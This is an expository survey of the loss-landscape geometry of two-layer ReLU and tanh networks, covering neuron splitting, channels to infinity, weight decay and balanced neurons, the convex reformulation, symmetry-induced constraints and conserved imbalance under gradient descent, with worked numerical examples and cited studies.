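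Another way to widen a ReLU network is to add neurons that output zero because their input before the ReLU is negative for every data point. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that this always preserves a minimum, and that the loss is flat in all the new weights. A tanh neuron whose input weights are zero also contributes nothing, but small changes to those weights can affect the output. In an experiment with ten data points, they added inactive neurons to tanh and ReLU networks that fitted the data, then perturbed all the weights slightly. The error on new data grew with the number of added neurons for tanh but not for ReLU. The experiment tests robustness to random changes in the weights, and does not show that training a wider ReLU network gives better results.

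### One spare neuron connects separate minima

Splitting also explains why minima that are isolated in a narrow network can be connected in a wider one. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) consider the narrowest network that can fit the data exactly. If it has r neurons and its solution is unique up to reordering them, the reorderings give r! isolated minima. Adding one neuron connects these minima through paths of zero loss.

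The extra neuron starts with output weight zero, so its input weights can change without affecting the function. We first change them to equal those of neuron 1, then gradually shift neuron 1's output weight to the extra neuron by moving λ from 1 to 0. Neuron 1 now has output weight zero and can replace another neuron in the same way. Repeating these moves can put the neurons in any order. In a deeper network, one extra neuron in each hidden layer is enough.

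The same moves connect sign-flipped copies in a tanh network. In the one-neuron example, every path from (a, w) = (1.313, 1) to (−1.313, −1) had to cross a point with loss ½. If the network has a second neuron with w = −1 and output weight 0, we can lower both output weights by 1.313 at the same rate. The output stays at 1.313 tanh(x) throughout, and the second neuron ends up as the flipped copy.

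Şimşek and colleagues also count the flat pieces that make up the connected set. For r = 3, the six isolated minima become 60 pieces when the network has four neurons. In 24 of these, one output weight is zero, and in the other 36, two neurons share their input weights. The count does not cover ReLU networks, where rescaling would have to be included, but the moves work for any activation.

Stationary points of networks too narrow to fit the data also become flat families in the wider network. Splitting cannot turn such a point into a minimum if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, because the Hessian at every point in its family then has one too. When a network has few spare neurons, these families can far outnumber the pieces of the global minimum. For example, if fitting the data takes 30 neurons and the network has 31, the formulas in Şimşek and colleagues give about 6.6 times as many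 families from a single stationary point of a 29-neuron network as there are pieces of the global minimum. If the network has 300 neurons, the ratio for all networks with fewer than 30 neurons together is below 0.00004, provided those networks don't have too many distinct stationary points.

These counts do not measure how many starting points lead to each piece, but the training results of Şimşek and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. On data generated by a four-neuron network, five-neuron networks reached a global minimum from only some of 50 random starts, while 45-neuron networks did so consistently.

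### Channels to infinity

λ can grow indefinitely along the line of split neurons without changing the function. Martinelli and colleagues found nearby regions, which they call channels to infinity, where the output weights also diverge with opposite signs, but the function changes and the loss keeps falling very slowly.

In a channel, two neurons have input weights w + εu and w − εu, where u is a vector of length one, and output weights s/2 + h/(2ε) and s/2 − h/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the input weights merge and the output weights go to plus and minus infinity. Their difference then acts as a derivative, and the pair's output approaches

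s σ(w·x) + h (u·x) σ′(w·x).

For example, with w = 1 and ε = 0.01, two tanh neurons with input weights 1.01 and 0.99 and output weights 50 and −50 compute almost exactly x(1 − tanh²(x)). The new term, which no single neuron of the original kind can compute, is a gated linear unit, meaning a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate σ′(w·x) that also depends on the input.

The evidence comes from 4,420 networks trained from ordinary random starting weights, most with one hidden layer and some with two or three. Martinelli and colleagues counted a run as ending in a channel if the norm of the weights exceeded 1,000, two neurons had nearly parallel input weights, and more than 90% of each late update lay in the directions of the channel. Some runs ended in channels on every dataset, and more did when the target function was rough. The losses of these runs were similar to those at finite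 minima.

Along a channel, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as ε², and the slope of the loss with respect to the output weights shrinks as ε³. The sharpness grows as 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the slope along the channel 1,000 times smaller and the curvature across it 100 times larger. Gradient descent with step size η gets stuck when the sharpness reaches 2/η, so the smallest ε it can reach is proportional to √η. Using a step size 100 times smaller makes this ε only ten times smaller. The point where training stops can easily be mistaken for an ordinary flat minimum.

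It is harder to establish whether the loss has its minimum at infinity. The solvers never stopped inside a channel, but they never got 1/ε above a few hundred either. Martinelli and colleagues therefore repeatedly halved ε and let training readjust the other weights, and the loss kept falling at the predicted rate. They have no general proof, but they could expand the loss analytically in an example with four weights and two neurons with S-shaped activation functions. In that example, the best solution lies at infinity, with a slightly lower loss than any finite setting of the weights.

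For ReLU, the evidence is limited to examples with infinitely many data points. One target is x₂ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, which two ReLU neurons approximate by

(ReLU(x₁ + εx₂) − ReLU(x₁))/ε.

This target jumps at x₁ = 0, so no finite weights reproduce it everywhere. But on a finite dataset with no point at x₁ = 0, the formula is exact at every data point once ε is small enough that x₁ + εx₂ always has the same sign as x₁. Reducing ε further does not change the loss, so the network reaches its best fit at finite weights.

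## What weight decay does to the flat directions

Rescaling a neuron and following a channel to infinity both make some weights grow without raising the training loss. Weight decay makes large weights costly. It adds (μ/2)(‖w‖² + a²) to the loss for each hidden neuron, where μ is a small positive number, so training minimises

L_μ = L + (μ/2) Σ (‖w_i‖² + a_i²).

Rescaling still preserves L, but it changes the penalty. For example, a neuron with a single input weight w = 4 and output weight a = 0.5 has a penalty of (μ/2)(4² + 0.5²) = 8.125μ. Rescaling it to w = a = √2 keeps the product aw at 2 and lowers the penalty to 2μ.

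### Every stationary point is balanced

At a smooth stationary point of L_μ, the gradient of L cancels the gradient of the penalty, so ∇_w L = −μw and ∂_a L = −μa. Substituting these into the identity w·∇_w L = a ∂_a L gives

μ‖w‖² = μa²,

so every neuron is balanced. This also holds at ReLU kinks. Rescaling by c changes L_μ only through the penalty, whose slope at c = 1 is μ(‖w‖² − a²). If this slope were not zero, either raising or lowering c would reduce the loss.

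If the penalty includes the biases, they count as input weights, so balance means a² = ‖w‖² + b². *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) uses this equation to reduce the stationarity conditions for a six-neuron network to those for the hidden weights and biases. For ReLU raised to the power p, the same derivation gives ‖w‖² = pa².

Weight decay can be slow to balance the weights. Under gradient flow on L_μ, the imbalance ‖w‖² − a² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2μt). With μ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 50,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value.

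### The forced flat direction gets curvature 2μ

The Hessian of L_μ is H + μI, where H is the Hessian of L. Without a penalty, the direction v = (w, −a) had Hv = 0 at a stationary point because the gradient of L was zero. Now that gradient is −μ times the weights, and the second-order identity gives

Hv = (−∇_w L, ∂_a L) = (μw, −μa) = μv.

Hence (H + μI)v = 2μv, so at every smooth stationary point of L_μ, each nonzero neuron's v is an eigenvector of H + μI with eigenvalue 2μ. The penalty and L each contribute μ to this eigenvalue.

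In the one-neuron example with x = 1 and target 1, the penalised loss is (aw − 1)²/2 + (μ/2)(a² + w²). If μ is below 1, the penalty replaces the curve of minima aw = 1 with a single minimum among positive weights, at a = w = √(1 − μ). The Hessian there has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries 1 − 2μ, so its eigenvalues are 2 − 2μ and 2μ. With μ = 0.1, the output is 0.9 and the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2.

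With μ = 0.0001, the new eigenvalue is 0.0002, which an analyst could easily mistake for numerical noise around zero. In some other flat directions, the curvature rises from 0 to μ instead of 2μ. This happens when a small change to w in that direction doesn't affect the neuron's output on the data points that activate it, and the neuron is strictly off for the rest.

Some flat directions survive weight decay. Suppose a ReLU neuron (w, a) splits into balanced copies (√γ w, √γ a) and (√(1−γ) w, √(1−γ) a), with γ between 0 and 1. Together, the copies compute the same function as the original and have the same sum of squared weights for every γ. Without a penalty, the split has three degrees of freedom. Weight decay removes the two that rescale the copies and keeps the one that changes γ.

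Sign flips and permutations preserve the penalised loss because they don't change the size of any weight. Joint flips also preserve it, unless they change a penalised output bias.

### A penalty on products

For any c > 0,

½(c²‖w‖² + a²/c²) = ½(c‖w‖ − |a|/c)² + |a|‖w‖.

The square vanishes when the neuron is balanced, so the smallest penalty in a rescaling family is μ|a|‖w‖. Minimising L_μ is therefore equivalent to minimising

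L + μ Σ |a_i|‖w_i‖

and then balancing the neurons. The two losses have the same minimum value and the same best functions, but their Hessians differ. Rescaling doesn't change the product penalty, so the directions v are flat again.

If we rescale every neuron so that ‖w‖ = 1, the penalty becomes μ|a|. Its slope keeps magnitude μ as a approaches zero, so it can make a exactly zero, which removes the neuron. In the one-neuron example, the product p = aw minimises (p − 1)²/2 + μp. The solution is p = 1 − μ when μ < 1 and p = 0 when μ ≥ 1, in which case the network outputs zero.

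### The convex reformulation

We can instead rescale each neuron whose output weight a is nonzero so that its output weight becomes 1 or −1. Its input weights change from w to u = |a|w, and its penalty becomes μ‖u‖. The neurons then form two groups, one whose outputs the network adds and one whose outputs it subtracts.

The problem is still not convex, because ReLU(u·x_k) is not linear in u. But ReLU(u·x_k) is linear in u as long as the neuron's activation pattern, the set of data points that activate it, stays the same. If two neurons in the same group have the same pattern, we can replace them with one neuron with input weights u + u′. The new neuron has the same pattern, and its output on every data point equals the sum of theirs. Its penalty is no larger than their combined penalty, since ‖u + u′‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖u′‖. An optimal network therefore needs at most one neuron per pattern in each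 group.

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, list all the patterns the data allow and give each pattern i two vectors, u_i⁺ and u_i⁻, one for each group. Let s_ik be 1 if pattern i contains data point k and 0 otherwise. Their programme is to minimise

½ Σ_k (Σ_i s_ik (u_i⁺ − u_i⁻)·x_k − y_k)² + μ Σ_i (‖u_i⁺‖ + ‖u_i⁻‖),

where both vectors must have a dot product with x_k of at least 0 when s_ik = 1 and at most 0 when s_ik = 0. The predictions are linear in the unknowns, the norms are convex and the constraints are linear, so every local minimum is global.

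This programme has the same minimum value as the penalised network if the network has at least m* hidden neurons. Here m* is the smallest number of nonzero vectors in an optimal solution of the programme, and it is at most n + 1. Each nonzero u_i⁺ becomes a balanced neuron with input weights u_i⁺/√‖u_i⁺‖ and output weight √‖u_i⁺‖. Each nonzero u_i⁻ becomes a neuron in the same way, but with a negative output weight.

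The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the inputs span r dimensions, there are at most

2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

patterns, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 100 data points this is 200 in two dimensions but nearly four trillion in ten. Pilanci and Ergen point out that the running time is polynomial in n for fixed r but exponential in r, and that this can't be avoided unless P = NP. They suggest sampling patterns from random input weights, which worked well in their experiments.

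Later work uses similar shortcuts. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero, which greatly reduces the number of possible patterns. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses a sample of patterns. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) covers leaky ReLU and absolute-value activations as well as ReLU.

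### Which stationary points correspond to convex optima

Training usually adjusts the weights directly and may stop at a stationary point that is not a global minimum. The convex programme also describes these points. For a neuron with a nonzero output weight, let q again be the sum of r_k x_k over the data points that activate it. At a smooth stationary point of L_μ,

μw = −aq.

Two neurons with the same activation pattern have the same q. If their output weights also have the same sign, their input weights must be parallel. Balance then gives ‖q‖ = μ for every nonzero neuron.

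Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that every Clarke stationary point of the penalised loss is balanced and has parallel neurons in this sense, including at kinks. At a kink, two neurons count as having the same pattern only if their dot products with each data point have the same sign or are both zero.

They also prove that every such point corresponds to a global optimum of a smaller convex programme containing only the patterns that occur in the network. If a stationary point is not a global minimum, it is therefore because its neurons lack some useful pattern. For networks with at least m* neurons, every global minimum can be obtained from an optimal solution of the full programme by splitting and reordering neurons.

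Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), targets 1, 0 and 0, and μ = 0.1. Six activation patterns are possible, and the optimal solution has one nonzero vector, (0.86, −0.79), which activates on the first and third points. The errors on those points are about −0.14 and 0.07, so q is about (−0.07, 0.07), and its length is 0.1, equal to μ as required. In two trials, they trained five neurons by gradient descent until the network was nearly stationary. The products a_i w_i all lay between zero and the optimal vector, so the trained neurons were split copies of the best single neuron.

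The smaller programme also explains the role of idle neurons, meaning those whose weights are all zero. Give such a neuron input weights |t|τ and output weight t, where τ is a unit vector and t is a small number of either sign. The loss changes by about

t|t| Σ r_k ReLU(τ·x_k) + μt².

Without a penalty, any nonzero sum allows the loss to fall, but with weight decay the sum must exceed μ in absolute value. If its absolute value is at most μ for every τ, the stationary point is a global minimum. The proof compares the network f with any other network g, which has output weights b_j and input weights z_j. The squared loss L is convex in the outputs, so L(g) ≥ L(f) + Σ r_k (g(x_k) − f(x_k)). The bound on the sums gives Σ r_k g(x_k) ≥ −μ Σ|b_j|‖z_j‖, and stationarity gives Σ r_k f(x_k) = −μ Σ|a_i|‖w_i‖. Together, these show that g cannot have a lower penalised loss than f.

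Any local minimum of L_μ with an idle neuron is therefore global, so a suboptimal stationary point with an idle neuron must be a saddle. If all the neurons are in use, a suboptimal stationary point could still be a local minimum. Wang and colleagues also give a test for global optimality that takes polynomial time in the number of data points. The test uses the full list of patterns, so it too is practical only when the inputs span few dimensions.

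### How weight decay changes the set of minima

Without weight decay, rescaling alone gives infinitely many global minima. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) shows that with weight decay, the input weights across all stationary points have only finitely many directions. Let m* be the smallest number of neurons that can reach the lowest regularized loss possible at any width, and let n be the number of training examples. With exactly m* neurons, there are finitely many global minima. With more neurons, continuous paths of global minima join some of them, and by n + 1 neurons at the latest, all the global minima form a single connected set.

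For one-dimensional inputs, Eshima and Yamada (2026) find in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* that a sufficiently wide, bias-free network has a (2m − 2)-dimensional set of global minima without an ℓ2 penalty and an (m − 2)-dimensional set with one. The penalty removes one dimension per neuron, as expected from the condition |w| = |a|.

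Weight decay leaves fewer global minima, which can make them harder to find. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) divide the weight space into regions in which every neuron keeps its activation pattern and the sign of its output weight. Without weight decay, about n/d neurons are enough to make regions with bad stationary points rare, where n is the number of training points and d is the input dimension. They prove that with weight decay, nearly all regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minima if the width is somewhat above min(n^d, 2^n).

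Boursier and colleagues show that a width of this order is necessary when the inputs are orthogonal. In that case, a neuron's activation pattern never changes during gradient flow, and a global minimum requires neurons with two particular patterns. With 40 orthogonal inputs, 20 with positive targets and 20 with negative ones, a network of 1,000 neurons has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a global minimum from random input weights, unless the penalty is very large. They do not determine how far above the minimum the final loss would be.

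On some constructed datasets, training from very small weights ends at a network equivalent to one neuron, although two different neurons would give a lower penalised loss. In wide networks, some of the remaining neurons almost always end up idle, so the end point is a saddle.

Whether weight decay shrinks all the weights to zero can also depend on the optimiser. Eshima and Yamada divide the network's output by a number α, which makes the penalty needed to produce a given output α times as large. If μ shrinks more slowly than 1/α as the network widens, the penalised loss of a wide enough network has its only global minimum where all the weights are zero. They trained networks on a small yacht hydrodynamics dataset with a penalty in this range. SGD shrank the weights to zero, but Adam did not, even though both used the same penalised loss. AdamW did not either, but it applies weight decay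 separately from its gradient steps. It can settle at points that are not stationary points of L_μ, so the results on balance do not apply to it directly.

### Mirror symmetries favour simpler networks

Sign flips and swaps of neurons still leave the loss unchanged when weight decay is added, but the penalty can change which networks training tends to reach. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2024) studies losses that stay the same when the weights are reflected in some subspace, called the mirror. The mirror for the sign flip of a tanh neuron contains the settings where all of the neuron's weights are zero, and the mirror for a swap contains the settings where the two neurons are identical.

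Let s be the distance from the mirror along some perpendicular direction. Reflection turns s into −s, so L is an even function of s and has zero slope at s = 0. If the curvature of L is never below −κ, then

L_μ(s) ≥ L_μ(0) + ½(μ − κ)s².

When μ exceeds κ, every minimum of the penalised loss therefore lies on the mirror. Ziyin proves this for any reflection symmetry of a smooth loss. A value of μ below κ can still be enough to hold a particular neuron at zero. Without a penalty, a zero tanh neuron has curvatures ‖q‖, −‖q‖ and zeros, where q = Σ r_k x_k. Weight decay adds μ to each, so they all become positive once μ exceeds ‖q‖. In the earlier tanh example, where q = −1, this requires μ > 1.

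Ziyin also proves that, under rescaling invariance, a large enough penalty favours setting both weight vectors to zero. The theorem assumes that the invariance also holds for negative factors, which excludes ReLU, but the product penalty leads to the same conclusion for ReLU neurons. The result for swaps is less informative about ReLU. If two identical nonzero ReLU neurons are at a global minimum, shifting weight between them gives another global minimum where they are no longer identical, so weight decay makes them parallel but not equal.

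Noise in SGD can have a similar effect. Close to the mirror, a step of size η multiplies s by 1 − η(ξ + μ), where ξ is the curvature of L on the current batch. Ziyin shows that s tends to zero if the average of log|1 − η(ξ + μ)| is negative. For small steps, this requires roughly

η > −2E[ξ + μ]/E[(ξ + μ)²],

where E is the average over batches. Suppose μ = 0 and ξ is 1 on half the batches and −1.2 on the other half. The average curvature is −0.1, so gradient descent on the full dataset moves away from the mirror. But SGD with η = 0.5 multiplies s by 0.5 on some steps and 1.6 on others. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, so s shrinks over time. The formula treats each direction separately, which is exact only if the batches share the same eigenvectors, as they do for a tanh neuron with one input and no bias.

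Ziyin trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. Neurons near the output formed blocks with highly correlated activity when weight decay was used, but rarely did otherwise. This fits the prediction for swaps, though the correlations don't show that the neurons' weights were identical.

Once neurons are idle or identical, gradient descent can't separate them, even if the task changes. Sareen and colleagues and Ziyin both connect this to loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task becomes worse at learning the next. In Ziyin's experiment, linear regression lost plasticity when each coefficient was a product of two weights but not when it was a single weight. Adding noise to the gradient or removing the symmetry prevented this. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) builds on symmetry removal with a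 method that removes all reflection symmetries, known or unknown, so that weight decay no longer pulls training towards them. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) adapts the noise condition into a warning sign that a network is about to stop learning.

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that moving into and out of such symmetric states explains much of how networks learn. In a network started from small weights, the loss fell quickly at about the times when pairs of neurons became distinct. This fits the hypothesis but does not establish what caused the drops. The paper also lists balanced weights as the symmetric state of a ReLU neuron and zero weights as that of a tanh neuron. The comparison is loose, because rescaling changes the weights of a balanced neuron,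 whereas a sign flip leaves zero weights unchanged.

### Weights split into several factors

Balance also appears when a single weight x is written as a product y₁y₂…y_K and weight decay applies to the factors. If f is the loss as a function of x, the penalised loss is

f(y₁y₂…y_K) + (λ/2)(y₁² + … + y_K²).

Setting the derivative with respect to the factor y_i to zero and multiplying by y_i gives x f′(x) = −λy_i². The left-hand side doesn't depend on i, so all the factors have the same size, |x|^(1/K). The penalty is then (Kλ/2)|x|^(2/K). With K = 2 this is λ|x|, the one-dimensional form of the product penalty. Multiplying one factor by c and dividing another by c leaves x unchanged, so without the penalty a nonzero weight has K − 1 forced flat directions. At a smooth stationary point, the penalized loss has curvature 2λ along each of these directions.

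Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, use this form to train networks with many zero weights. With K ≥ 3 factors, the equivalent penalty |x|^(2/K) on a weight x is steeper near zero than |x|, so it favours zeros more strongly. Its slope is unbounded near zero, but the factored loss is smooth. Xu and colleagues prove that at each stationary point of the factored loss, the equivalent penalised loss has zero slope with respect to every nonzero weight.

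Writing each weight x as a product of factors y₁⋯y_K, with a penalty of (λ/2)Σyᵢ² on the factors, leaves many unwanted stationary points at zero. Let f(x) be the unpenalised loss. With two factors, the Hessian at y₁ = y₂ = 0 has eigenvalues λ + f′(0) and λ − f′(0), so training can move the weight away from zero if |f′(0)| exceeds λ. With three or more factors, f contributes nothing to the Hessian there, and all the eigenvalues equal λ. Zero is then a local minimum, however much lower f is at another value. For f(x) = (x − 1)²/2 with K = 3 and λ = 0.1, the penalised loss is 0.5 at zero and about 0.145 at the best value, x ≈ 0.90.

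Even without weight decay, gradient descent can fail to move a weight past zero. Xu and colleagues consider the loss (x − 1)² with x = y^K for odd K, starting from y = −1. With a step size below ¼, gradient descent never gets past zero to the solution at y = 1. Their method, ReWA, avoids this problem by adapting the step size of each weight, which also changes the effective penalty. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ReWA gave sparser networks than a penalty on |x| while preserving test accuracy.

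## Which stationary points training can reach

Without weight decay, gradient flow keeps each neuron's imbalance ‖w‖² − a² at its starting value, which limits the weights that training can reach. Two starting points that give the same function can therefore lead to different stationary points, one with low loss and one with high loss. Weight decay drives every neuron's imbalance towards zero.

### The conserved imbalance

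Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∇_w L and a at the rate −∂_a L, so ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∇_w L and a² at the rate −2a ∂_a L. These last two rates are equal because rescaling invariance implies w·∇_w L = a ∂_a L, so ‖w‖² − a² stays constant. For ReLU raised to the power p, the conserved quantity is ‖w‖² − pa².

*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) traces this law to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who derived it for linear networks in 2013. Du, Hu and Lee proved in 2018 that it also holds for deeper networks with ReLU and similar activations, even at the kinks.

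Rescaling is the direction in which the imbalance changes fastest, since the gradient of the imbalance is 2(w, −a). Gradient flow always moves at right angles to this direction. In the one-neuron example, it follows curves of constant w² − a², which cross the curves of constant aw at right angles.

If w and a are both nonzero, the neuron's rescaling family contains exactly one point with any given imbalance, because c²‖w‖² − a²/c² rises from minus infinity to infinity as c grows from 0. Fixing the imbalance therefore hardly restricts which functions the network can represent, though it does restrict the paths between them.

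It also determines which member of a family training ends at. In the one-neuron example with target 1, the minima satisfy aw = 1, and at imbalance C their sharpness is

a² + w² = √(C² + 4).

Gradient flow from w = 1 and a = 0.5 ends at a minimum with sharpness 2.14, while gradient flow from the rescaled start w = 10 and a = 0.05 ends at a minimum with sharpness 100.02. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which conserved quantities correlated strongly with convergence speed and the sharpness of the final minimum.

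### When an output weight cannot change sign

If C is negative, a² = ‖w‖² − C is at least −C, so |a| never falls below √(−C). The output weight can't pass through zero, so it keeps its sign throughout training.

A ReLU neuron with w = (1, 0) and a = 2 has imbalance 1 − 4 = −3, so |a| stays at or above √3 ≈ 1.73. If the only data point is x = (1, 0) with target −1, the neuron initially outputs 2, and gradient flow shrinks both w and a until w reaches zero, where a = √3. The neuron then switches off, and the loss stays at ½. This is a local minimum, since in a network with one output only a neuron with a = 0 can be an escape neuron.

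Rescaling the starting point by 3 gives w = (3, 0) and a = 2/3. The function is the same, but the imbalance is now 9 − 4/9, about 8.56. This time a reaches zero while ‖w‖ is still 2.93, and then becomes negative. Training ends at w = (2.94, 0) and a = −0.34, where the output is −1 and the loss is zero. Any rescaling factor above √2 makes the imbalance positive and removes the barrier.

A balanced neuron can't change the sign of its output weight either, but for a different reason. With one output, ∂_a L = w·q, where q is again the sum of r_k x_k over the data points that activate the neuron. Balance means ‖w‖ = |a|, so a changes at a rate of at most |a|‖q‖. It can therefore shrink exponentially but cannot reach zero in finite time. Nurisso and colleagues credit this case to Boursier and others (2022).

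With several outputs, a is a vector, and a negative imbalance only keeps it outside a ball around the origin. One component can pass through zero while another grows to compensate, so the vector can move around the ball. A positive imbalance constrains the input weights in the same way. With at least two inputs, they can move around the origin, but a single input weight cannot change sign.

### Counting the regions

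Nurisso and colleagues count the regions into which these barriers divide the weight settings with given imbalances. Let N be the number of hidden neurons with negative imbalance and P the number with positive imbalance.

| Inputs | Outputs | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| two or more | two or more | 1 |
| two or more | one | 2^N |
| one | two or more | 2^P |
| one | one | 2^(N + P) |

A bias acts as an extra input weight, so the last two rows apply only to networks without biases.

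With one output and at least two inputs, the signs of the N output weights identify the region. Many regions are equivalent because we can reorder the neurons and then rescale them to restore the original imbalances. Reordering and rescaling can change which neurons have positive output weights but not how many do, so there are N + 1 kinds of region. For example, ten neurons with negative imbalance give 1,024 regions of 11 kinds.

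Even regions of different kinds may contain equally good solutions. If a function needs one neuron with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight, a ten-neuron network can represent it in all but two of the 1,024 regions. Gradient flow may still fail to find the solution in those regions, but not because of the sign barrier.

Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated the barrier with a network of two neurons and no biases. They trained it to fit −(x₁ + x₂) on 8,000 points drawn from the unit square. They rescaled the starting weights to set the imbalances to 0.1 or −0.1 and ran gradient descent for 500 steps. The step size was 0.01, small enough that the imbalances changed by less than 1%.

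When both imbalances were −0.1 and both output weights started positive, the network's output could never be negative, so its mean squared error could not fall below 7/6, the error of a network that always outputs zero. When the second neuron had imbalance 0.1 instead, its output weight changed sign and the network learned the target.

The second experiment used a two-class breast cancer dataset, with 100 random starts per setting. For networks with nine hidden neurons, the average test loss was 0.69 when no neuron had positive imbalance and 0.27 when all nine did. With 256 hidden neurons, it was 0.69 when none had positive imbalance and 0.19 when half or all did.

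A loss of 0.69 is ln 2, the loss of a network that gives each class a probability of ½. If the output weights started with random signs, a 256-neuron network would have had many of each sign, so the sign barrier alone would not have kept the loss that high. Neurons with negative imbalance can also lose their input weights and switch off, as in the worked example, which may have contributed.

The usual random starting weights rarely cause the problem when there are many inputs. Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, gives input weights a variance of 2/d and output weights a variance of 2/m. With 100 hidden neurons, the chance that at least one has negative imbalance is 63% for two inputs and 0.02% for ten, according to the formula of Nurisso and colleagues. Xavier initialisation, another common choice, makes the output weights larger relative to the input weights, which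 raises the chance for ten inputs to 72%. One neuron with negative imbalance among 100 is seldom a serious obstacle.

*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to feed-forward ReLU networks with any pattern of connections. In these networks, whether the reachable set is connected depends on bottleneck neurons and on balance conditions for parts of the network.

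### Saddles reached from tiny starting weights

The imbalance also limits which saddles training can approach. In a ReLU network with one output, every saddle has an escape neuron, which has zero output weight, so its imbalance there is ‖w‖² and cannot be negative. If all the neurons start with negative imbalance, every stationary point that gradient flow approaches is a local minimum, though it may be a poor one, like the minimum with loss ½ above.

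A neuron with positive imbalance C can be an escape neuron only where ‖w‖ = √C. The saddle at w = (1, 1) and a = 0 from the two-point example has imbalance 2, so gradient flow can approach it only from starting points with that imbalance.

Wu and colleagues apply the law to training from tiny weights. Multiplying a fixed set of starting weights by a small number s makes every imbalance proportional to s², so the imbalances vanish as s goes to zero. If gradient flow comes arbitrarily close in this limit to a stationary point that is not a local minimum, that point has an escape neuron with a = 0. The neuron's imbalance is zero, so w = 0 as well. The only saddles that training approaches from vanishingly small weights are therefore those where some neuron's weights are all zero.

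Earlier studies of training from tiny weights had described saddles of this kind, and in 2024 Kumar and Haupt pointed out that there might be other kinds. The corollary rules out other kinds for networks with one output. It also implies that every path from a saddle to lower loss changes the weights of an escape neuron, so some neuron that was still tiny has to grow, as happened twice in the 50-neuron experiment. Separating a group of larger neurons that point the same way is not enough to leave the saddle, although it can be with smooth activations.

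### How finite steps change the imbalance

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size η, and one step changes the imbalance from C to exactly

C + η²(‖∇_w L‖² − (∂_a L)²).

The terms proportional to η cancel because of the same identity as before. In the one-neuron example with error r, the derivatives are ra and rw, so the new imbalance is

(1 − η²r²)C.

Hofmann (2026) derives this formula in *The Map Behind the Flow* and points out that the imbalance shrinks whenever η|r| is between 0 and √2. For the neuron with w = (1, 0), a = 2 and target −1, the first error is 3, so a step of size 0.1 changes the imbalance from −3 to −2.73. The neuron still switches off after three steps, with a at 1.62 instead of 1.73.

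With several inputs, Hofmann finds a second term that can work against the first. The analysis uses a linear neuron, but the same algebra applies to each neuron of a ReLU network with one output, away from the kinks. Since ∇_w L = aq and ∂_a L = w·q, the new imbalance is

(1 − η²‖q‖²)C + η²(‖w‖²‖q‖² − (w·q)²).

The second term is never negative and is zero only if q and w are parallel or one of them is zero. If C is negative, both terms raise the imbalance, so every step with nonzero q weakens the sign barrier. If C is positive, the first term usually lowers the imbalance and the second raises it, and either can be larger.

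### How large the drift is

Each step changes the imbalance by an amount proportional to η², but a smaller step size requires more steps to cover the same distance. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that after k steps of SGD with bounded gradients, the total change is at most proportional to η²k. Dividing the step size by ten and taking ten times as many steps makes this bound ten times smaller.

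Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured the drift for whole layers, using the difference between the squared norms of consecutive weight matrices. The total drift grew as the step size η raised to a power between about 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the architecture, loss function and width. Halving η therefore reduced the drift by a factor of between two and three.

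The imbalance can drift for much longer at the edge of stability. Cohen and others found in experiments that the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the weights oscillate. The oscillations keep the gradient away from zero, so the imbalance keeps changing.

In the one-neuron example with target 1, gradient descent can settle only at a minimum with sharpness of at most 2/η. Since the sharpness is √(C² + 4), the final imbalance must satisfy

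|C| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1).

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study this example with the central flow, a smooth curve that approximates the average path of the oscillating weights. They prove that the imbalance moves towards zero while the weights oscillate. In three simulations with step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96, the imbalance stopped at the limit above (0.97 for a step size of 0.9), so the neurons became more balanced but not fully balanced.

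Hofmann calculates that gradient descent brings the sharpness below the limit of 2/η, rather than just down to it. If gradient descent starts close to the curve of minima, where the sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the oscillation grows, reduces the imbalance and dies out. The final sharpness is about as far below 2/η as the initial sharpness was above it.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis derive a formula for each neuron's drift in two-layer ReLU networks. In tests with three neurons, it correctly predicted both increases and decreases. The formula holds only while the oscillations leave every neuron's activation pattern unchanged. In longer simulations, the oscillations changed at least one pattern in fewer than ten steps.

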